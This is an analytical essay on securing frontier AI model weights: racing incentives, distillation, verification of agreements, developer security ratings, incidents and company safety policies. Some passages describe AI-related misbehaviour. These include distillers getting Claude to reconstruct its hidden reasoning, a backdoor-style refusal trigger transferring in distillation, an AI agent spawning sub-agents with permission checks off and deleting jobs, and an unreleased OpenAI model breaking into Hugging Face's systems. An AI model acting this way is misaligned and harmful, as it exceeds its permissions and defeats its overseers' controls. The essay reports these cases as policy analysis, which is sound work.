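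Countries may race less hard for a lead that is easy to steal. Jordan, in *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so hardly anyone would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever first built AI of human-level generality could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. The real world lies in between, but Jordan thinks that even small improvements in security make racing more appealing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related point that attacks, or the threat of them, can keep the leaders from rushing ahead, which makes a big advantage harder to achieve.

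*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race to superintelligence, warns that a national project may provoke a rival to intervene militarily if espionage is impossible. On this view, a rival that can copy the results has less reason to bomb the data centre.

The investment example can be used to test the first argument. In it, insecurity calms the race only if the chance of theft is at least 70 percent. At that point the model's expected value no longer exceeds $10 billion, so the developer doesn't build it and there is less to race for. Below 70 percent, the developer builds the model anyway, and a higher chance of theft only makes a close race more likely. Raising the chance from 10 to 60 percent, for example, would not stop the developer from building and would make a close race six times as likely.

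Even near-total insecurity may not deter a developer. If the model earned $12 billion from customers, the developer would build it however likely a theft was. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion article, describes companies competing for users, developers and high valuations. A company could still gain much of this if China stole its model. Jordan could answer that developers have different thresholds, so a small change in security will always deter at least one of them. That seems plausible for a government deciding whether to start a programme, but less so for a company whose whole business is selling frontier models.

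Weak security is also unlikely to last. If a state stole a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the victim's government would probably respond by imposing strict security on its developers. The race would then continue with strong security in both countries, but they would be nearly level, and neither would have the lead that might have let it wait.

Theft would also spread beyond two countries. A developer that can't keep out one intelligence service may fail to keep out several others, and any of them could pass on the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights could carry risks like those of openly published models, potentially without any of the mitigations. Slowing down for fear of theft does not help a leader stop a criminal group that already has its model. Brundage thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping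 frontier models away from smaller states and non-state groups. Each might even prefer the other to protect its models well, much as each would generally prefer the other to guard its nuclear weapons well.

Role-playing games provide a little evidence, though players risk much less than governments do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games, but good outcomes still almost always required coordination between actors with strong reasons to compete.

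The warning about military intervention is harder to answer, because excellent security in an unrestrained race could frighten a rival. Part of that fear comes from not knowing what the other side has. Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, sees such uncertainty as the main source of instability. She proposes that states track computing power and monitor energy use so that each can see roughly what the other is doing. A government could allow this, and publish its models' test results, while keeping the weights secure. These measures would not reassure a rival that can see it is losing. *The Manhattan Trap* recommends mutual restraint for that situation, which is a better remedy than security weak enough for thieves to take the weights.

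### Whether distillation makes guarding weights less worthwhile

A rival may not need a model's weights to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher), and anyone who can use the teacher can collect its answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that the teacher's written-out reasoning is especially useful because the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. Models trained this way can do well in mathematics and coding at a fraction of the usual training cost.

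Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes covert distillation campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese companies since February. It gives counts for five of them, over periods of two weeks to three months, which total about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba was responsible for 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. Claude doesn't show users its raw reasoning, but returns a coded reference to it. DeepSeek and Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text of the reasoning.

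China's government rejects such accusations. After American security agencies named six Chinese companies on 8 September, the commerce ministry called the charge groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter restrictions on them, but it saw the traffic itself and describes it in detail. It is far harder to establish how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. The American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original architectural changes, according to The Indian Express' *China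 accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*.

Developers have reason to pay for isolated networks and two-person approval even though distillation works so well, and one reason is that stealing the weights can give a rival the same ability sooner. In a position paper on open-weight models, Anthropic says that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or beyond. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and distillers come close to matching it by September. A thief who copies the weights in January has that ability eight months earlier. Good security protects those eight months, and the period grows if the developer delays the release. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. A rival that wants a model like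 that has much more reason to steal the weights.

Protecting the weights of a model that has been on sale for a year does less to hold back a competitor. It still matters against criminals, because distillation requires the skill and computing power to train a new model, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

Distillation also copies a model incompletely. Anthropic reports that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the student, but its research found that dangerous biological and cyber abilities can, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also reports uneven transfer. Teachers that had trained on the questions of a difficult science test improved their students' scores on it, even when the students saw only number sequences that the teachers had written. A hidden tendency to refuse whenever a certain trigger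 appeared transferred only weakly this way. It transferred much better when the students learned from the teacher's probability scores for each possible next word, which anyone holding the weights can compute. A distiller therefore can't be sure which abilities and behaviors the student will acquire, while someone who steals the weights has the complete model, including refusals that further training can remove.

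Because the developer runs the service, it can also defend against distillation by closing accounts, demanding proof of identity or giving less useful answers. The American agencies suggest moving suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These defences are imperfect, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* warns that policymakers and lawyers may rely on them too much, but some work. Zhipu, another of the seven companies, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model, which they judged less well protected.

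If distillers go where protection is weakest, better defences at the interface will make a model's weights a more attractive target. Distillation is therefore a poor reason to neglect the weights, except for old models whose abilities competitors have already matched. CNN also cites Google's threat researchers, who say hackers are increasingly targeting companies' AI models and source code.

### Why an agreement would depend on secure weights

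Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would run a certain dangerous model outside approved data centres. Inspectors could count chips and check records, but one stolen copy running elsewhere would defeat the rule even if both governments kept their word. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring that centre closely. They include weight security among the measures countries would have to start on early. Weight security also matters for testing, because a country that evaluates another's model needs to know it has been given the model in actual use and not a tamer version.

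A state that agreed to slow down AI development would have to trust its own security to know that its restraint wasn't giving a thief time to catch up. It would also need evidence about the other side's security to trust that the other side's models stayed under the agreed controls.

Each country would have to prove its security to the state most likely to attack it. An inspector who knows a network well enough to vouch for it also knows a good deal about how to break in. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI arms control in general faces a similar obstacle, because military and civilian uses are so entangled that monitors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Even a very thorough inspection couldn't prove that no copy of a model had ever left, only that taking one would be difficult.

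Technology could reduce how much inspectors need to see. Some AI chips can already run code that both parties have approved without revealing either party's data to the other, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would resist attack by a well-resourced state. They call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order" and say that most of the methods they survey need years of research.

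One of the more promising ideas is a physical limit on how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. The limit would let the chips answer users' questions but not take part in a large training run spread over several sites. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code. It would also slow down anyone trying to copy the weights out, so one inspection could provide evidence about both training and theft.

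A country that is behind also has reason to hesitate, because better security closes off one way to catch up. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says that stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which would help talks with Chinese experts about safety. Chinese officials may well see it differently. Scher and Thiergart themselves note that strict chip controls and very strong weight security might let the United States do without international cooperation, at least for a while. The same security measures could support an agreement or replace one, and China would have difficulty telling which the United States intended.

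The US and Chinese governments have not yet agreed on verification. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but according to War on the Rocks, neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It calls for further research and testing and considers how the two countries could develop methods that both trust.

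Brundage thinks AI security may be so difficult that the two countries have to choose between working together to achieve high security and both remaining insecure. He suggests that security designs could be tested in the open scientific literature. Each side could then look for weaknesses in a published design without entering the other's buildings. Inspectors would still have to confirm that a facility matched the design, but they would need to learn fewer of its secrets.

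## How secure the leading developers are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below it. A company at SL3 can probably keep out organised criminals and disgruntled employees, but not a capable state. The ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah. Reuters' account doesn't name the assessors or the controls that fell short. It also doesn't specify whether the assessors used RAND's 2024 benchmarks or the 262 controls that RAND published in August 2026.

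One named expert, the former White House official Brianna Rosen, agrees with the ratings. She has studied the two companies' security practices and told the newspaper that neither is even fully at SL3, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, offered no rating but said that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

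Falling slightly short of SL3 can matter a great deal, because a single missing control may let a criminal gang reach the model weights.

In the replies Protothema reports, neither company disputed the ratings. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security on which government and industry have to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, but a company at any level of RAND's scale could say this.

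### What Anthropic has disclosed about its defences

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, provides a partial check on the company's rating. It describes a tier of safeguards called ASL-3, which is Anthropic's own label and not a level on RAND's scale, despite the similar name. ASL-3 security aims to protect weights from most attackers outside governments, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-like resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

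Anthropic's term "sophisticated insiders" covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal a model, and RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees. Anthropic therefore promises less protection against insiders than SL3 requires, which fits Rosen's judgement. The company may do more than it promises. For example, it requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, which hinders insiders as well as outsiders with stolen accounts.

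The February report lists ten notable security controls. Some of them match measures in RAND's 2024 benchmarks.

| Measure in RAND's benchmarks | Level | On Anthropic's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware login keys | SL2 | Yes |
| Weights on servers only | SL2 | Partly: a block on copying weights to cloud storage outside the secure area |
| Two-person approval | SL3 | Yes, for access to weights |
| Cap on outgoing data | SL3 | Partly: a limit on the speed of transfers |
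| Restricted interfaces to the weights | SL3 | No |
| Insider threat programme | SL3 | No |
| Encryption of weights while in use | SL4 | No |
| Completely isolated network for weight storage | SL5 | No, only separation between more and less sensitive networks |

Anthropic may have left some measures off the list, since describing every defence would help attackers, so the list is better evidence of what the company has than of what it lacks.

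Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* in August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's account of the document, the company listed the same ten controls and again left sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers. Anthropic knows its own systems but has no inside view of its rivals', and the claim makes its own shortfall look more ordinary.

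The August report attaches caveats to six of the ten controls, but the public version redacts the caveats and doesn't identify those controls. Outsiders therefore can't tell, for example, whether the two-person rule covers every route to the weights.

Anthropic also expects security to get harder. It rents computing power from more and more providers, some with less mature security, and each new site gives attackers another target. AI models are improving faster than defences, so attackers gain better tools. Tighter defences against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

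What attackers could steal is also becoming more valuable. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report revealed "Model 2", an unreleased system that is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and is intended only for internal use.

All of this evidence comes from the developers themselves. The thezvi review credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming faults, but only on the presumption that it hasn't silently left out the worst. A trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so. A developer that publishes its failures can also look less secure than one that keeps quiet about worse ones.

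### Breaches and leaks

The December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Incidents at other developers suggest some of their weaknesses, though a single failure isn't enough to rate a company on RAND's scale.

OpenAI's best-known breach happened in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and taken details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the company lost algorithmic secrets but not weights. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because no customer data was involved and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

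In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of Google's trade secrets. According to the indictment, he spent about a year pasting material about Google's AI chips and data-centre software into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. The case concerns Google's hardware and software, so it is not direct evidence of how well Google DeepMind guards its model weights.

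An xAI employee posted an access key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that the key still worked nearly two months after a security company had warned the employee, and that anyone who found it could have queried private models, including unreleased ones. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. Meta's main public case is still the 2023 leak of a model's weights, which RAND counted in its study.

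Anthropic had several failures in 2026:

- In March, Fortune reported that a misconfigured content system had left unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of the then-secret Mythos model.
- Days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, because a routine software update included a file from which anyone could reconstruct it. The company blamed human error for both leaks.
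- In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two of them. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

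The contractors could use Mythos Preview but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could end the misuse by cancelling a key.

None of these break-ins or exposures involved the theft of frontier weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of such weights as of December 2025. The Meta leak doesn't contradict this, since Meta had shared that model with outside researchers and someone passed it on.

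Developers often miss their own security failures, which makes the lack of a confirmed theft less reassuring. Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip, and outsiders found the open DeepSeek database and the xAI key. In another case at Anthropic, described by rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident but has no record to check. If an agent had copied files instead, staff might not have noticed.

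From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's data vendors used models without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. This gap weakened protection against misuse and exposed no model weights, but it shows that a company can go most of a year without noticing that a control it considers critical has failed.

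### Difficulty, scarce specialists and secret intelligence

The ratings and incidents show weaknesses but not their causes. Racing may be one cause, but developers and outside experts more often mention three others: high security is technically hard, few people know how to build it, and companies can't see what intelligence agencies know about their attackers.

Technical difficulty is a convincing explanation for why developers can't stop attacks by states. Important parts of an SL5 system still need development, and Anthropic's statement that no developer can stop such attackers also fits.

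Even so, some high-security hosting is already possible. Anthropic's February report mentions Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work, which runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user has a security clearance and works inside an accredited network. Amazon and the US government have solved part of the problem for a small group of vetted customers. They haven't shown that hundreds of researchers could develop a new model under the same conditions, and companies fear slowing that research down.

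Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation for falling short of SL3, which RAND thinks a developer can reach within a year. The detailed standard came out only in August 2026, so a company slightly below SL3 in December could be on schedule. But RAND published its benchmarks and list of priorities in May 2024, and two and a half years is a long time to remain below SL3 for technical reasons alone.

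A shortage of specialists could affect every level. Few people have defended a network against an intelligence service, and a developer can't train more in a few months. The best public staffing figure is a projection from October 2024, when Anthropic estimated in its policy that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would take 5 to 10 percent of its employees. For a company of 3,000 people, that would be 150 to 300.

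Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 employees to safety and security projects suggests that people were available and that a shortage of staff had been partly a matter of priorities. The figure doesn't separate security from safety, though, or show how many of those employees had security experience. A good machine-learning engineer may be able to build a narrower interface to the weights, but would be less useful for catching a foreign agent on the staff.

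Staffing numbers also measure how much effort a developer puts into security, rather than how well protected it is, and spending figures would have the same problem. A security team that doubles in size while the company triples may be falling behind.

Rosen emphasises that companies lack classified intelligence. This probably limits their defences against states, because they can't prepare specifically for an attack method that only spy agencies know about. They can still prepare in general by building the independent layers of defence that RAND's benchmarks require.

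The incidents were ordinary lapses. Putting a password on a database, cancelling a leaked key or checking the settings of a content system didn't require secret intelligence or overcoming the technical limits that make SL5 so difficult. Something other than missing intelligence or those limits must therefore explain the failures.

### The evidence that racing weakens security

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had gone through long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said the entire industry had an incentive to put rapid development first. Saunders left OpenAI in early 2024, so he can't say how well it protects its models now.

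After the 2023 breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He says the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denies this and disputes his description of its security. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that slowing down by 10 percent for security might hurt one company against its rivals, but that the United States would be better off if all its developers did so.

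Both men saw the company from the inside and describe the pressure that the economic models predict. But staff who leave and speak out are unlikely to be typical, and colleagues who thought the security was adequate had less reason to testify. Employees also cannot observe how much the company would have spent on security without rivals.

Other staff have confirmed that there is a race without linking it to security. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026) reports that Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, wrote that AI companies are racing to build machines much smarter than any human. In a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he expects the technology he works on to destroy the value of his own skills. He felt he had no choice but to join in,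 because other companies' models would advance even if he slowed down. Liu was writing about his career, but a security manager could similarly reason that if delay won't stop dangerous models from appearing, it will only make the company fall behind.

Expert interviews have a different weakness. Rosen, Neuberger and the specialists RAND consulted can judge which defences are missing, and Rosen expects that adding the strongest ones would slow development, but this doesn't establish that a company rejected them to avoid the delay. The experts' backgrounds may also shape their answers, since people who spent their careers in government are likely to notice what government could add.

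Racing could also weaken security without anyone deciding to cut it. In February, Anthropic's most capable public model ran on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, and the company has since said that growth across providers is one reason defence is getting harder. A developer expanding this fast can enlarge its security team every month and still become easier to steal from. But a company with no competitors might expand almost as quickly if customers wanted its product, so part of the blame belongs to growth itself rather than to racing.

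The lapses may also reflect convenience rather than competitive pressure. According to the February report, most Anthropic employees who used Claude Code let it make code changes and run simple commands without approving each one. When staff did review a command, they tended to be inattentive because they almost never found anything malicious. People skip tedious checks in industries without such pressure too, and any of the ordinary lapses in the incidents could have happened at a bank or a ministry.

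A developer that ignores the harm a security breach would do to outsiders may have weak defences even without rivals. The December ratings don't distinguish this cause from competitive pressure.

Anthropic decided to delay its next model by at least six weeks, partly for security, and its chief executive considers that delay substantial. The decision rules out the strongest version of the claim about competitive pressure, in which competition leaves a developer no choice at all. Someone who thinks racing matters could still argue that the delay is remarkable only because companies in a race so rarely accept one, and a single case can't settle that.

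The controls a company adopts may reveal more than its overall grade about why its security has gaps. A developer racing its competitors should have hardware keys but lack the controls that slow research, whereas a merely careless developer should lack both. Anthropic's controls look more like those of a racing developer. They include hardware keys, approved devices, hourly logins for privileged accounts and network monitoring, but not the restricted interfaces that would keep most researchers away from the raw weights. The two-person rule is an exception, since it does slow researchers down.

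Technical difficulty could produce a similar pattern, because building a good interface takes longer than buying login keys. Internal records could separate the explanations by showing which controls the security team proposed, how much delay it expected from each, and why managers said they refused or postponed them. Public evidence suggests that technical difficulty and missing intelligence explain much of why developers can't stop attacks by states. Racing is plausibly part of why they have been slow to reach SL3, but nobody outside the companies can say how much it has contributed.

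## Company commitments that depend on what rivals do

Outsiders can't read the internal records that would show why managers postponed a security measure. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each explained, in a published frontier safety policy, how rivals' conduct affects the safeguards they promise. Anthropic's policy is the best documented because the company has revised it eight times and explained the changes.

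### A promise to pause, with an exception

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first such policy from any company, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, hence the name ASL-3. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company had to pause development and release.

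Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception for rivals' behaviour. The first version limited the exception to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, widened it considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund think that many readers took the pause for a binding promise and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

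### The narrowing of ASL-3 and the dispute that followed

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders, including any employee with standing access to the systems that process model weights.

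Anthropic's explanation was unrelated to competition. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic reasons that these people are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets round a model's safeguards) than through theft, so the few employees able to steal the weights hardly change the risk. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief who shares one stolen copy could also supply large numbers of people. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders, since criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

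Anthropic previously planned to do more about insiders. Its non-binding plan for ASL-3 from October 2024, included in the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), mentions a structured insider threat programme and research tools that work without direct access to the weights. Neither appears on the company's February 2026 list of controls.

In late 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably not meeting even the narrower standard. Under ASL-3, Anthropic still promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Its models run in many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, its staff could reach the machines, alter the access records and extract the weights. Anthropic had published a paper on hardware protections against such attacks, but Habryka noted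 that most were not yet standard practice.

He objected that Anthropic's policy promised something the company wasn't doing. He didn't think Anthropic was reckless for using the three companies' data centres, and he estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Two people at Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, said the May change had put this kind of theft out of scope. He read "insiders" as a term that could include people at partner companies.

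Habryka estimated that such a definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, a far smaller group. He wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to systems instead. His impression was that the weights were well protected against partners' staff who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights.

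Another participant brought up Amazon's Nitro hardware, which gives Amazon's staff no access to customers' data. The security company NCC Group had examined it and found no gaps. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of breaking such protections.

The dispute remained unresolved. Anthropic had written the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, so outsiders could only argue about the wording, without being able to inspect the security. The interpretation of one disputed word also changed how many potential thieves the standard covered, perhaps by a factor of twenty or more.

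### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic mainly argued that pausing posed a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

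Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. Capability tests had proved ambiguous, so results that seemed to show a model crossing a threshold weren't convincing grounds for other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And although Anthropic had managed ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost, higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

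To illustrate how hard the higher levels are, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible. That judgement supports only part of the change, because the standard Anthropic stopped promising to reach on its own was roughly SL4, which a company might be able to reach alone if it accepted the delay.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of its capability thresholds bear directly on theft:

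| When a model can... | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
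| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, with controls that bind even the chief executive |

The recommended level of security would fall if more developers and countries accepted the same rules. Anthropic would base that level on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so members would not have to guard their weights against each other. This assumes that members don't steal from each other, which someone would have to check.

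Anthropic's aim in the last row is that theft should not significantly help even groups backed by the most capable states to cause a catastrophe. Even SL4 may fall short of this, because it is not meant to stop those states' top-priority operations.

Anthropic sets out its next steps in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had launched the planned security research projects. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a general improvement in security was due by July 2027, but the company expected that AI able to automate research might arrive as soon as early 2027. The most dangerous models could therefore exist months before the protection planned for them.

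The four smaller revisions since February have left this structure in place. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. Until version 3.4 in July, the company promised all staff with regular clearance the full text of its risk reports. It now guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. This improves security because fewer people can leak the secrets in a report, but it weakens accountability because fewer can notice if a redaction hides something important.

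The new policy's security commitments are harder to breach than the old policy's. During the dispute over ASL-3, Karnofsky had come to think that the old policy's level of detail was unlikely to be a good idea, and version 3 is much less detailed. Disputes over procedure have continued. For example, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company probably missed a version 3 deadline for explaining that model's risks.

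### What Anthropic would do in three situations

An appendix to the policy contains the commitments that depend explicitly on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
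- Competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that same argument. It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's measure reduces a major risk significantly more than its own and that it could do the same at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

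The first commitment follows the logic of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more care. The second and third are closer to the situation Askell and colleagues describe, in which a developer acts on what it expects others to do. Under these two, Anthropic will take more care if it knows that its rivals do.

As thezvi points out, the appendix leaves out probably the most likely case, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in that case, though it says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. If it goes ahead partly because its rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, it has to publish its reasoning about them, and its board and the trust that helps govern it have to approve the risk report.

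Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. This is a serious limit for security, which outsiders struggle to judge. A rival could be at SL4 but unable to prove it, and the commitment to match that rival would never take effect. Reliable outside verification would make these clauses more demanding without changing their wording.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word theirs

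OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to safeguards for models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability, but lets it reduce them if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

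Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Its conditions are stricter than the exception in Anthropic's second version, under which a rival needed only to be about to cross a threshold. But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a low minimum. If the rival's weights had only SL1 protection, OpenAI could drop to SL2 and still meet it. OpenAI would then be constrained mainly by the condition on overall risk, and it judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

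This version of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework expressed a similar idea more loosely. It recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they do much less for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It warned that DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Unlike OpenAI's clause, it didn't require DeepMind to make a public announcement or keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's.

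These arguments are weaker for security than for pausing. A developer that pauses alone loses time and may gain nothing, whereas one that secures its weights also protects its own lead. The public benefits too, but less so if a thief can get an equally capable model from a careless competitor. One such model is enough for a terrorist group, but a foreign state may want several, along with the methods behind each. Good protection at one company therefore remains useful even when another has little.

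### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI accepted delays in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. On 18 August it announced that, for two weeks, it had paused work on its latest models intended for release at the reinforcement learning stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused development work over safety. In July, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. There was also early evidence that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

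OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued with smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company still reported significant costs and delays to its research. New monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20 percent.

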